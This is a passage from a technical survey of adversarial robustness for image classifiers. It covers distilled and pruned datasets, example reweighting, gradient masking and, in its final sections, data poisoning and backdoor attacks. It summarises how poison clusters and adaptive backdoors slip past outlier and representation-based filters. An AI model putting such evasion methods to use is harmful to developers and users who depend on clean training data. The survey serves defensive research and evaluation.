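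Li, Ma and colleagues introduced the most recent method, C²R, in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* in May 2026. They argue that robust accuracy depends on the images closest to being misclassified, so averaging over all images wastes effort on easy ones. C²R attacks each image, calculates its robust margin (the correct class's lead over the next-highest score after the attack), and then works through the images from the smallest margin to the largest. The loss also pulls the network's representations of an image and its attacked version together while pushing those of other classes away.

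Li and colleagues (2026) report that C²R improves robust accuracy by 2.8% on average over earlier methods, but their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable. The table compares C²R with D⁴M, which uses a diffusion model to generate typical images of each class and has no robustness objective.

| Budget | 1 image per class: C²R | D⁴M | 10 images: C²R | D⁴M | 50 images: C²R | D⁴M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
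| Clean | 35.04% | 23.39% | 48.31% | 48.16% | 64.73% | 69.81% |
| 1/255 | 24.10% | 14.75% | 30.56% | 32.19% | 40.67% | 43.00% |
| 2/255 | 21.20% | 7.88% | 18.95% | 18.51% | 22.49% | 21.77% |
| 3/255 | 17.60% | 4.24% | 6.38% | 10.23% | 8.67% | 9.45% |
| 4/255 | 13.36% | 1.93% | 2.31% | 5.07% | 3.56% | 3.50% |

C²R is clearly more robust than D⁴M with one image per class, though its clean accuracy is only 35%. With 50 images per class, the two are about equally robust, and D⁴M's clean accuracy is five points higher. The robustness objective therefore seems to help very little once the dataset is large enough to train a moderately accurate network.

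Li and colleagues (2026) do not report AutoAttack at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, but the other attacks they report at that budget already put a low upper limit on C²R's robust accuracy. With 50 images per class, one of these attacks reduced accuracy to 0.10%. With one image per class, the lowest accuracy was 4.17%.

C²R's main problem is low robustness rather than gradient masking. With 50 images per class and a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was similarly low under PGD (4.93%) and AutoAttack (3.56%). The small adversarially trained network of Tsilivis and colleagues scored 26.18% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while C²R's network, which is also small and convolutional, scored 22.49% at only 2/255 with 50 images per class. However, C²R's network learned from only 500 images, so the comparison does not show how well the method would work on a full-sized dataset.

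### Storing adversarial examples in the dataset

A simpler approach is to compute adversarial examples once and put them in the training set. The competition entry by Zhong and colleagues did this for a fifth of its images. Because the examples had to be useful for any network, the team chose attacks that work across models. They averaged the outputs of five networks, randomly transformed the image at each step, and smoothed the gradient so that it would depend less on any one network. Each adversarial image combined an ℓ∞ perturbation with an ℓ2 one.

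| Network | Clean, original → new dataset | Adversarial test images, original → new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 99.28% → 96.30% | 34.28% → 62.42% |
| DenseNet121 | 98.63% → 95.04% | 31.84% → 61.50% |
| PreActResNet18 | 98.66% → 93.30% | 33.75% → 58.34% |
| VGG16 | 98.66% → 94.94% | 37.17% → 58.86% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.91% → 84.74% | 43.25% → 46.99% |

PreActResNet18 improved by almost 25 points, although it was not among the five networks used to make the examples. MobileNetV2, which was among them, improved by less than four. The benefit can therefore carry over to other architectures, but using a network to make the examples doesn't guarantee that it will improve much.

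The fixed test images were much easier to classify than images produced by a white-box attack. Networks trained on the original data classified 32% to 43% of them correctly, whereas a white-box attack at 8/255 normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to about 0%.

Some of the test images may also have been in the training set. Zhong and colleagues drew their 50,000 training images from all 60,000 in CIFAR-10, including its official test set, and the organisers built their own test set from CIFAR-10. Such an overlap would help to explain why networks trained on the original images reached clean accuracies of 98% to 99%.

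Anyone could find out how robust these networks are by running AutoAttack on them. So far, the results show only that training on stored adversarial examples helps against similar examples that someone else made in advance. That is useful if an attacker can't query the model or see its parameters.

### Why changing parameters works better than changing data

Rewritten data can make a normally trained network somewhat robust to small changes. In the best-supported example, the network correctly classifies about a fifth of test images under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. That dataset's robustness came from an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the highest AutoAttack accuracy for any of these rewritten datasets is 1.19%, while adversarial training gave even the small networks between 19% and 35%.

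Tsilivis and colleagues could not explain why adversarial training, which adjusts the parameters, produces real robustness while adv-KIP, which adjusts the data, produces masking. Both methods use gradients to reduce the loss on attacked images, and both recompute the attack as they go.

One plausible answer is that a fixed dataset does not change in response to the network trained on it. During adversarial training, a network that is confidently wrong on an attacked image has a high loss, and the next update corrects it. Standard training on a fixed dataset never attacks the new network, so the network can grow more confident without this correction. This explanation fits the difference in confidence that Tsilivis and colleagues measured, and it also applies to stored adversarial examples.

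But it can't be the full explanation, because the kernel models had vanishing gradients too. Each round of adv-KIP attacks the latest version of the kernel model itself, so the optimiser could adjust the data in response. One possible reason adv-KIP failed is that it can adjust so many values, about 123 million for 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. With that many, flattening the gradients that PGD follows may be easier than removing the adversarial examples.

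Li and colleagues (2023) concluded more broadly that the vulnerability comes from both the data and the model, and that a defence has to address both. The evidence is consistent with this, but it doesn't identify what the model contributes. An explanation of the model's role would have to show why using the same PGD attack to adjust a network's parameters produces real robustness, while using it to adjust a kernel model's training images produces masking.

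## Experiments that remove, select or add training examples

A defender can choose which pictures the network learns from instead of changing the pictures themselves. If data pruning gave robustness under standard training, it would require the least computation of any defence, since the defender would train on fewer pictures and would not need to compute attacks.

### Pruning without adversarial training

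Few studies, if any, seem to have tested directly whether removing training examples makes a neural network robust without adversarial training. Removing points until the classes separate protects nearest-neighbour classifiers, but studies that prune data for neural networks under standard training generally measure only clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues came close in their study of hard examples. They gave one network standard training on the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images and another on the 10,000 hardest, and the networks reached 78.46% and 77.60% clean accuracy respectively. They attacked the adversarially trained versions of these networks but report no robust accuracy for the standard ones.

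Indirect evidence suggests that pruning alone would achieve little. Since the classes in CIFAR-10 are already far apart, a defender would have to find a subset in which fragile features no longer predict the label, and such a subset may be tiny. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of the 10,000 weak features points to the wrong label in only about one example in 740. A defender who deleted examples until this average no longer predicted the label could keep fewer than 200 of 50,000.

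### How to score an example

Nearly all published work on pruning for robustness prunes data during adversarial training, where it saves computation or adds a few points of robust accuracy. The defender must score each image to decide which to remove.

One kind of score estimates the image's margin, its distance from the decision boundary. The true boundary between classes such as cats and dogs is unknown, so researchers measure the distance to a trained network's boundary. They can use the DeepFool algorithm to search for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, or count how many PGD steps an attack needs to alter it. They can also use a substitute that takes less computation, the gap between the network's output for the correct class and its next-highest output.

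Other scores use the history of a training run. The error score is the fraction of passes through the data after which the network mislabels an image, so 45 of 90 gives 0.5. Dynamic uncertainty measures how much the network's confidence in the correct label varies over ten successive passes, averaged over the run. If the confidence alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, the score is about 0.32. If it stays at 0.2, the score is 0, the same as for an image the network always gets right. Pruning images with low uncertainty can therefore remove those the network never learns as well as easy ones, whereas pruning by error removes only one kind.

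Scores based on a training run require training on the full dataset before removing anything. A developer can avoid this by scoring a small subset and estimating the other scores from similar images.

### Pruning to save computation

In *Less is More* (2023), Li, Zhao and colleagues tested how far they could shrink CIFAR-10 during adversarial training. They trained on 30% of the images at a time and chose a new subset every 20 passes. Adv-GLISTER searches for the subset that gives the lowest loss on attacked validation images, while Adv-GRAD-MATCH searches for the subset whose combined gradient is closest to that of the full training set. They also tested Bullet-Train, an existing method that keeps every image but computes a full attack only for those near the decision boundary. The results are for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES.

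| Method | Images kept | Clean | AutoAttack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 100% | 82.73% | 49.06% | – |
| Bullet-Train | 100% | 84.60% | 47.93% | 2.16× |
| Adv-GLISTER | 30% | 77.62% | 41.61% | 3.45× |
| Adv-GRAD-MATCH | 30% | 75.67% | 42.19% | 3.01× |
| Adv-GLISTER with Bullet-Train | 30% | 79.21% | 40.77% | 5.66× |

The paper's abstract describes the accuracy of pruned training as similar or superior to full training, but pruning lowered robust accuracy by about seven points and clean accuracy by five to seven. On CIFAR-100, where the team removed half the images, Adv-GLISTER lowered clean accuracy from 55.85% to 51.26% and robust accuracy from 23.39% to 20.57%. Bullet-Train lowered accuracy much less and made training a little over twice as fast.

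These results also lack a comparison with a random 30% of the images, which would show whether the careful selection helped. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) had reported that choosing images by their loss could shorten training and improve robustness on MNIST, but Li and colleagues themselves point out that random selection in that work did better than the loss-based method on clean accuracy, robustness and speed.

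In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on CIFAR-10, removing the images with the lowest dynamic uncertainty. They calculated this uncertainty either from attacked images during adversarial training or from clean images during standard training. They also used random subsets throughout their experiments.

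| Share removed | Chosen by | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.42% | 54.19% |
| 25% | Uncertainty, adversarial training | 83.90% | 52.58% |
| 25% | Uncertainty, standard training | 81.72% | 50.22% |
| 25% | Chance | 79.22% | 47.58% |
| 50% | Uncertainty, adversarial training | 80.19% | 41.04% |
| 50% | Uncertainty, standard training | 76.21% | 39.47% |
| 50% | Chance | 77.38% | 44.93% |

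When a quarter of the images were removed, choosing them by the best score gave robust accuracy five points higher than choosing them at random. When half were removed, random choice gave higher robust accuracy than any of the scores. Pruning did less harm under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where removing 25% of the data using a score based on the frequencies in each image's confidence curve lowered robust accuracy only from 72.97% to 72.91%.

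The two ways of calculating uncertainty agreed on only about two thirds of the images when half had to be removed, compared with the half expected by chance. An image that matters little for clean accuracy may therefore matter for robustness, so a developer who wants a robust model can't safely reuse a dataset pruned for standard training.

Removing a quarter of the images made training about 1.5 times as fast, but that speedup doesn't count the time spent on the full adversarial training run that produced the scores. To avoid that run, Nieth and colleagues trained on 100,000 generated images and combined the scores for those images with scores for the original CIFAR-10 images. They gave each of two million further generated images the average score of its nearest scored neighbours, and kept the million with the highest estimates.

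At 8/255, the network trained on the selected million scored 62.29% under AutoAttack, while one trained on a random million scored 63.13%. Selecting the same number from each class raised the score to 63.56%, but clean accuracy was 90.50%, against 90.86% for random selection. With 10,000 test images and no repeated runs reported, the 0.4-point gain over random selection could easily be due to chance.

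A smaller experiment shows that the estimated scores are part of the problem. When half of 50,000 generated images were removed, robust accuracy was 48.52% with removal by true scores, 45.37% with random removal and 42.11% with removal by estimated scores. When only 25% were removed, using estimated scores gave better robust accuracy than random removal, 50.39% against 47.95%. Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, report a correlation of 0.54 between estimated and true scores. They list the same 25% results as CIFAR-10 results, although the training images were generated.

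### Removing hard examples to improve robustness

Lee and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10 to test their argument that memorising hard examples makes networks less robust. They ranked the images by error over the training run, then removed either the hardest 10,000 or the easiest 10,000. Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and barely changed clean accuracy.

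The robustness figures come from adaptive auto attack (A3), a faster relative of AutoAttack, so they are not strictly comparable with AutoAttack results. The gain peaked with about 20% of the images removed and shrank as the perturbation budget decreased.

Several further experiments support the idea of memorisation. A network adversarially trained only on the 10,000 hardest images had 8.68% accuracy under attack, below the 10% expected by chance with ten classes, while one trained on the 10,000 easiest had 39.56%. The hard images were usable in standard training, so wrong labels can't be the main reason they are hard.

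In another test, the team gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels before adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points, but robust accuracy at the end of training fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%, so the correct labels had apparently contributed almost nothing to robustness. Removing the same images instead raised robust accuracy to 48.81%.

In a third result, the network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when it trained on them, and 0% when it did not. This is less convincing than it looks, because Lee and colleagues had selected images that networks kept mislabelling even without an attack, so failure on them under attack is unsurprising.

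Pruning requires a cut-off, and the best one depends on the dataset and budget. The team therefore proposed difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which keeps every image but asks for less confidence on hard ones. If an image has a difficulty of S, on a scale from 0 to 1, its correct label gets a target probability of

1 − (1 − λ) × S

and the other labels share the rest. With λ = 0.5, the easiest image keeps a target of 100%, an image with S = 0.2 gets 90%, and the hardest gets 50%. The network no longer has to become certain about an image that it can only memorise.

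The table compares DPLS with removing the hardest 10% of training images and with ordinary label smoothing, which gives every image the same target. The networks are WideResNet-28-10s trained on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Mądry's method: clean | A3 | TRADES: clean | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 87.19% | 51.80% | 85.66% | 54.08% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 52.56% | 84.07% | 54.64% |
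| Equal smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% | 86.32% | 54.02% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% | 85.36% | 55.19% |

Equal smoothing used the same average target as DPLS, about 90%, so the benefit comes from where DPLS applies the smoothing. DPLS also gained more robust accuracy than pruning and lost less clean accuracy. Neither method saves much computation, because the team applied each change after 90 of 110 training passes. Pruning 10% of the images for the last 20 passes saves less than 2% of the computation.

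Smoothing can also mask gradients. On SVHN, DPLS raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but under A3 only from 35.20% to 42.01%. Lee and colleagues noticed that this pattern resembled gradient masking, so the seven-point gain under A3 is more credible than the larger gain under PGD.

### PUMA and the limits of removing hard images

Maroto and Frossard (2024), in *PUMA*, tested pruning on a much larger training set of CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images. They trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES and removed the 12% of images that an earlier network had mislabelled after every pass of its own training. They also tried removing the easiest 22%, which that network had almost never mislabelled. They measured robustness with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on differences between the network's scores, and did not report AutoAttack results.

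| Training set | Clean | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Random 22% removed | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| Hardest 12% removed | 86.05% | 58.40% |
| Easiest 22% removed | 88.87% | 57.40% |
| Hardest and easiest removed | 87.13% | 58.39% |

Removing the hard images lowered clean accuracy by almost two points and did not improve robustness. For roughly the first 100 to 150 of 400 training passes, networks trained without hard images were more robust than those trained on equally small random subsets. By the end of training they were less robust, and the gap was larger when more hard images were removed.

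Maroto and Frossard looked for an explanation using a problem with a known true boundary. One linear classifier, the teacher, labels random points, and another, the student, learns from them. Under standard training with plenty of data, the student learns much faster if it skips the points far from the boundary, because they carry little information. Under adversarial training this advantage disappears. An attack can push a point with a small margin across the true boundary, and the student then learns a wrong label for the altered point. If 50 of 1,000 points can be pushed across, removing the 500 farthest points raises their share from 5% to 10%. Removing both the far points and those with margins smaller than the attack budget restored the fast learning.

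Removing both groups did not work on photographs (last row of the table), probably because many images that are hard for a network to classify are still valid after an attack. PUMA therefore removes only the images with the largest margins and weakens the attack on those with the smallest. If an image's margin is 3/255, PUMA attacks it with a budget of 3/255 instead of 8/255. If the network already mislabels an image and would need a change of 2/255 to label it correctly, PUMA applies that change.

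With about 20% of the images removed, PUMA reached 90.65% clean accuracy and 58.42% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 89.91% and 58.18% with none removed. Weaker attacks therefore accounted for about two points of the gain in clean accuracy, and pruning for less than one. Measuring the margins with a better network raised clean accuracy to 91.37% at nearly the same robustness.

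PUMA did worse on a harder dataset, a 100-class selection from ImageNet-21K. TRADES scored 38.28% on clean images and 14.56% under attack. PUMA without pruning scored 43.69% and 13.05%, and removing 10% of the images cut its accuracy under attack to 7.22%. More than 80% of the images in the dataset had margins below 8/255, so PUMA weakened the attack on most of them.

### Why the two studies disagree about hard images

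The scoring method is unlikely to explain why removing hard images helped in one study and not in the other. PUMA uses margins, but in their pruning test Maroto and Frossard chose the hard images by how often a network mislabelled them, which is almost the same score that Lee and colleagues used. Timing is also a weak explanation. Lee and colleagues usually removed images late in training, but in the experiment with random labels they removed them from the start and the model still became more robust.

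The amount of data is the most plausible cause. Lee and colleagues trained their network on each of 50,000 images 110 times. In the PUMA experiments, the network trained on each generated image about 14 times on average, and generated images made up 70% of every pass. If hard images do harm because the network memorises them, they should do less harm when each is repeated fewer times. Large amounts of generated data are also known to reduce robust overfitting. Once memorisation is no longer a problem, removing hard images loses information without any benefit.

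Results for DPLS fit this explanation. With TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, it added 1.1 points of robust accuracy. With a million generated images and a related training method, it added about half a point, from 57.26% to 57.81%. It added equally little without generated images when combined with another remedy for overfitting, which perturbs the network's weights during training. DPLS and extra data may partly correct the same problem.

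Lee and colleagues also used a larger network and a stronger attack, and a half-point effect could depend on either. An experiment that removed the same hard images, trained the same network and varied only the number of generated images would settle the question, but nobody appears to have run one. In each study, though, removing hard images lowered clean accuracy.

### Choosing which images to attack

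A developer can also save computation by keeping every image but attacking only some of them. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked a quarter of each batch and trained on the rest unaltered. Their main method picks images at random but favours those where the correct class has a small lead, so an image with a lead of 0.5 is four times as likely to be picked as one with a lead of 2.

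With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave 79.32% clean accuracy and 40.25% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Attacking every training image gave 78.73% and 38.02%, and attacking a random quarter of them gave 71.28% and 30.23%. Selecting images whose gradients matched the batch average did only slightly better than random selection, at 73.48% and 32.19%.

The comparison with random selection suggests that images near the decision boundary are the most useful to attack during training. The claim that the method matches full adversarial training is weaker, because the baseline was poor. Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 46.74% accuracy with the same architecture under AutoAttack, a harder test. The attack was probably weak as well, since an undefended network kept 11.55% accuracy, whereas PGD at 8/255 normally leaves almost none. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their tests but report no results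 for it.

The reduction in training time was also modest, at 22% (from 256 minutes to 199), although the paper describes it as nearly a twofold speed-up.

### The rise and fall of geometry-aware weights

Weighting training images is a more gradual alternative to pruning them. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which gives images near the decision boundary more weight in training. The paper argued that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, so they should use what they have on the images that shape the boundary. Lee and colleagues gave nearly the opposite advice. They found that giving hard images less weight raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.20%.

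GAIRAT counts the PGD steps κ, out of a maximum of K, for which an image keeps its correct label. One version of its weight is

w = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 × (1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2

With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image gets a weight of 0.98 if the model first misclassifies it after three attack steps, 0.5 if after five, and 0.02 if after seven. An image that the model still classifies correctly after all ten steps gets almost no weight, so GAIRAT comes close to pruning it. The method then rescales the weights within each batch.

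On CIFAR-10 without added data, a WideResNet-32-10 had a reported accuracy of 53.76% under 20-step PGD, seven points more than with ordinary adversarial training. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, re-tested the method with one change to the attack. They multiplied the network's scores by 10 before computing the loss, which doesn't change any predicted label.

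| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | 20-step PGD, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.62% | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| GAIRAT | 85.49% | 53.76% | 43.89% |

Multiplying the scores made the attack weaker against ordinary adversarial training but much stronger against GAIRAT. With more steps and restarts, the lowest accuracies were 46.08% for adversarial training and 43.27% for GAIRAT, so GAIRAT, which had led by seven points, was now behind by about three.

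Hitaj and colleagues attribute the original figure to gradient masking caused by the weights. Part of the reason may be that the usual loss pushes an image towards all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. If two wrong classes score 1.0 and 0.8, the push towards the first is only 1.2 times as strong as the push towards the second. Multiplying the scores by 10 makes it 7.4 times as strong, so the attack concentrates on the class most likely to succeed. Running PGD for 200 small steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack alone would not have exposed the problem.

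The GAIRAT network was still robust, but no more than it would have been without weighting the training examples. The re-test did not include AutoAttack on this network. A version trained with extra data had scored 59% under AutoAttack, but extra data raises robustness by itself, so it is hard to tell how much the weighting contributed.

### Training-set size across 36 models

Adding generated images to adversarial training has raised robustness far more than any of these selection methods. Larger datasets may also help models that never trained on attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, some with labels and some without. On average, attack success rates were 3.2% lower with ten times as much data and 13.4% lower with a model ten times as large.

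By that estimate, increasing dataset size about 18,000-fold, the whole range covered, would lower attack success by roughly 14%, about as much as making the model ten times larger. Some models trained on carefully selected images, such as DINOv2, also did better than others trained on far larger but less selective collections. Because the models also differed in architecture and training method, the averages don't isolate the effect of adding images to one model's training set.

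This study also uses the word "attack" more broadly. Its six categories were random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulated objects, common corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style. All were black-box, and none was an adaptive attack designed against a particular model. The results therefore reflect how models handle unusual images more than they reflect worst-case robustness. A model could do well on all six and still have almost no accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

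## When the attacker controls part of the training data

The experiments with rewritten, pruned and generated images all started from training data that nobody had tampered with. Many developers can't count on this, because they take data from public websites, users or outside contractors. If an attacker supplies some of the examples, a defender can remove the cause of the attack by finding and deleting them.

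### What poisoning can do

Targeted poisoning makes the finished model mislabel one input the attacker chose in advance, such as a particular photograph. The attacker doesn't need to alter that photograph. Predictions on other inputs barely change, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem.

A backdoor makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a phrase in a text. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

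Other attacks lower the model's accuracy on everything. Developers can notice the drop before they deploy the model, though they may not know which training examples caused it.

### Filters that look for outliers

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by whether they work before, during or after training. Filters work before training, scoring every example and discarding the most suspicious ones. The model then trains as usual on the rest. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters, each based on a different assumption about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones.

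| What the filter measures | Assumption about the poison |
|---|---|
| Distance from the average of the example's class | Poison lies far from that average |
| The same distance, but only along the line joining the two class averages | Poison is unusual in the direction that separates the classes |
| Loss under a model trained on all the data | The model fits poison badly |
| The part of the example that the main patterns in the data don't explain | Clean data follow a few main patterns and poison doesn't |
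| Distance to the fifth-nearest training example | Poison is isolated |

In one study, adding 3% poisoned examples to the training data of linear classifiers raised test error from 3% to 24% on a spam-detection task built from Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. This happened even though the defender's filters discarded 5% of each class, more than the attacker had added. An attack counted as successful only if it raised the error substantially whichever filter the defender used. Earlier attacks, which had not taken filters into account, failed this test.

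The new attacks worked because poisoned examples can make one another look normal. The nearest-neighbour filter removes a single email that is far from all the others, but it keeps ten nearly identical odd emails because each has nine near neighbours. Ten similar examples also influence training more than one does, so the model fits them better and their loss is lower. A small group can't move a class average far, so to get past the two distance filters, the team searched for harmful examples that those filters would accept.

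Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. Even so, one of their attacks raised the error on pictures of dogs and fish only from 1% to 8%, and it hardly affected a classifier that separates handwritten ones from sevens. Earlier work had proved that the two distance filters limit the damage on those digits when little of the training data is poisoned. So outlier removal can be enough on some datasets, but a filter's success against attacks that weren't designed to evade it is poor evidence that it is enough on a particular dataset.

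### Filters that inspect a trained network

Later filters look for poison in the internal representations that enter a neural network's final layer. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. If that data contains a backdoor, the network might have to learn to label a truck "frog" when it has a patch on it. The patch then has to outweigh everything else in the picture, so the network tends to respond very strongly to it.

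The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering divides the representations of each class into two groups and removes a group that looks suspicious. Both methods rely on the assumption, called latent separability, that poisoned and clean images have clearly different representations.

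Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed backdoor attacks to violate the assumption that poisoned and clean images form separate groups in a network's latent space. Their attacks discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone, partly by including images that carry a trigger but have correct labels. The poisoned images then keep more of the features of ordinary ones.

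The table shows how often the trigger worked on a ResNet-20 retrained on CIFAR-10 after filtering. Each attack used 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the training set. SCAn and SPECTRE are newer filters that analyse the representations with more refined statistics. A blended trigger is a faint pattern laid over the image.

| Filter | Ordinary patch | Ordinary blend | Adaptive patch | Adaptive blend |
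|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 89.0% | 97.5% | 76.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 1.3% | 58.6% | 93.1% | 62.0% |
| Activation clustering | 1.1% | 87.8% | 97.5% | 76.0% |
| SCAn | 1.0% | 87.8% | 97.5% | 78.2% |
| SPECTRE | 0.8% | 5.7% | 94.8% | 69.0% |

Three of the four filters did badly even against the ordinary blended trigger. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in all six existing attacks tested, but at most 7% in the adaptive ones. Clean accuracy stayed above 91% throughout, so the developer would not have noticed the attack from it.

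The adaptive attacks depend on poisoning only a few images. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled images to 1,000, the filters began to detect them again. The attacks also left some difference between the poisoned and clean groups, which the team could see because they knew which images were poisoned. A better filter might detect that difference without being told which images are poisoned.

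### Another meaning of "robust" pruning

Papers on data pruning sometimes use "robust" to mean tolerant of bad training examples, which is easy to confuse with robustness to adversarial examples. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2025) selects a small subset from a dataset in which almost half the examples may be corrupt, and lists adversarial attacks among the kinds of corruption.

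Many pruning methods rely on the average. This method replaces it with the geometric median, a central point that a minority of extreme values can't move far. In one dimension, this is the ordinary median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, the average is 202 and the median is 3.

A network trained on the resulting subset may still mislabel a test image when its pixel values change by 8/255. A stable centre doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because a network can learn a trigger from 150 poisoned images that barely move the average of a class of 5,000.

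### Training against simulated poison

Instead of searching for poison, a developer can train the network to resist it. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training for this purpose. Their algorithm repeats one cycle:

1. Draw a batch of training images and split it at random, so that about 75% act as poison and the rest as targets.
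2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the poison images slightly, in five steps, so that training on them would push the current network towards giving the targets that wrong label.
4. Train the network on both groups with their original labels, then draw the next batch.

Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the altered images are meant to cause mistakes on other images, as an attacker's poisoned images would. The simulated targets change with every batch, so the developer doesn't need to know which image the real attacker has targeted.

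The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Gradient matching, the strongest attack in the study, crafts poison that changes the model during training much as the mislabelled target would.

| Attack | What the developer trains | No defence | Same attack simulated | Gradient matching simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
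| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, from a pretrained one | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Final layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Final layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

The team downloaded poisoned images that other researchers had made with MetaPoison, so that attack was fixed. For the other attacks, the team assumed an attacker who knew the defence. When the developer trained from scratch, this attacker trained a separate network with the same defence and settings and designed the poison against it. When the developer started from a pretrained network, the attacker knew that network exactly.

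Training on simulated gradient-matching attacks also protected against the other attacks, so the developer may not have to guess the attacker's method. But the results for targeted attacks come from 20 trials or fewer, and zero successes in 20 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 17%.

In from-scratch training against gradient matching, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32%. It also lengthened training from 16 minutes to just over four hours.

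Geiping and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that included the simulated poisoning in the attacker's calculations. This matched the defence more closely, but gradient masking made the attack weaker, so they instead used the attacker who trains a defended copy. As with evasion, the failure of an adaptive attack is only weak evidence of robustness.

Some evidence suggests that the protection is real. In an undefended network, the poisoned images surround the target in the internal representations and cause the network to misclassify it. The defended network instead assigned nearby poisoned images to the target's true class, contradicting their training labels, much as it would with ordinary labelling errors.

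Filtering worked better than simulated poisoning in one test, where the developer retrained only the final layer. Spectral signatures and activation clustering each reduced the Bullseye Polytope attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, with clean accuracy above 91%. Simulated poisoning reduced it to 10%, with clean accuracy of 88.64%. The test favoured the filters, because the poisoned images clustered around the target and the team gave some filters the number of poisoned images.

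The filters failed when the attacker put a visible patch on 5% of the training images. The trigger worked on the undefended network 70% or 80% of the time, depending on the patch, and between 69% and 87% of the time after either filter. The filters also lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points. They probably failed because the patched images all came from a single class and made up about half of it, so they were no longer a small group of outliers.

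Searching for the worst possible patch during training, the closest counterpart to PGD, took six hours and barely helped. Pasting random pieces of other training images into each picture, and adjusting the labels to match, reduced the attack's success rate to about 26%. This took no extra time and lowered clean accuracy by at most half a point.

### Why ordinary adversarial training stops some poisons

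Ordinary adversarial training gives a provable kind of protection when the attacker changes training images only slightly and leaves their labels correct. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied such attacks, which aim to lower the model's overall accuracy. They proved that, for any classifier and any attacker who stays within the budget,

average loss on the original data ≤ average worst-case loss on the altered data

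Each original image lies within the budget of its altered version. If an attacker raises a pixel value from 100 to 108, adversarial training with a budget of 8 covers every value from 100 to 116, including the original. A classifier that does well across that range also does well on the unaltered image.

An artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones, shows how the poisoning works. An attacker can shift every weak feature in the training set until it indicates the wrong label. A model trained in the standard way learns this reversed pattern and misclassifies clean test data. An adversarially trained model ignores the weak features, so reversing them has little effect.

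Tao and colleagues tested six poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Standard training on the poisoned data gave clean accuracy between 9.40% and 61.35%, compared with 94.62% when the training data was unpoisoned. Adversarial training on the poisoned data gave between 82.84% and 86.74%. Adding random noise to the training images hardly helped.

Filtering would help little here, since the attacker can alter every image and leave no clean ones to keep. But adversarial training lowers accuracy if nobody has poisoned the data. The same network scored only 85.18% after adversarial training on clean images.

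The proof also requires the defender's budget to be at least as large as the attacker's. It doesn't cover attacks that use wrong labels or a visible patch, which changes a few pixels by far more than 8 levels. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoor attacks stronger.

Against targeted attacks, this defence can greatly reduce clean accuracy when the budget is large. Geiping and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training reduced Bullseye Polytope's success from 100% to 5% when they retrained the final layer. Clean accuracy fell to 77.80% with a budget of 8/255 and to 58.98% with 16/255, the budget the attacker actually used.

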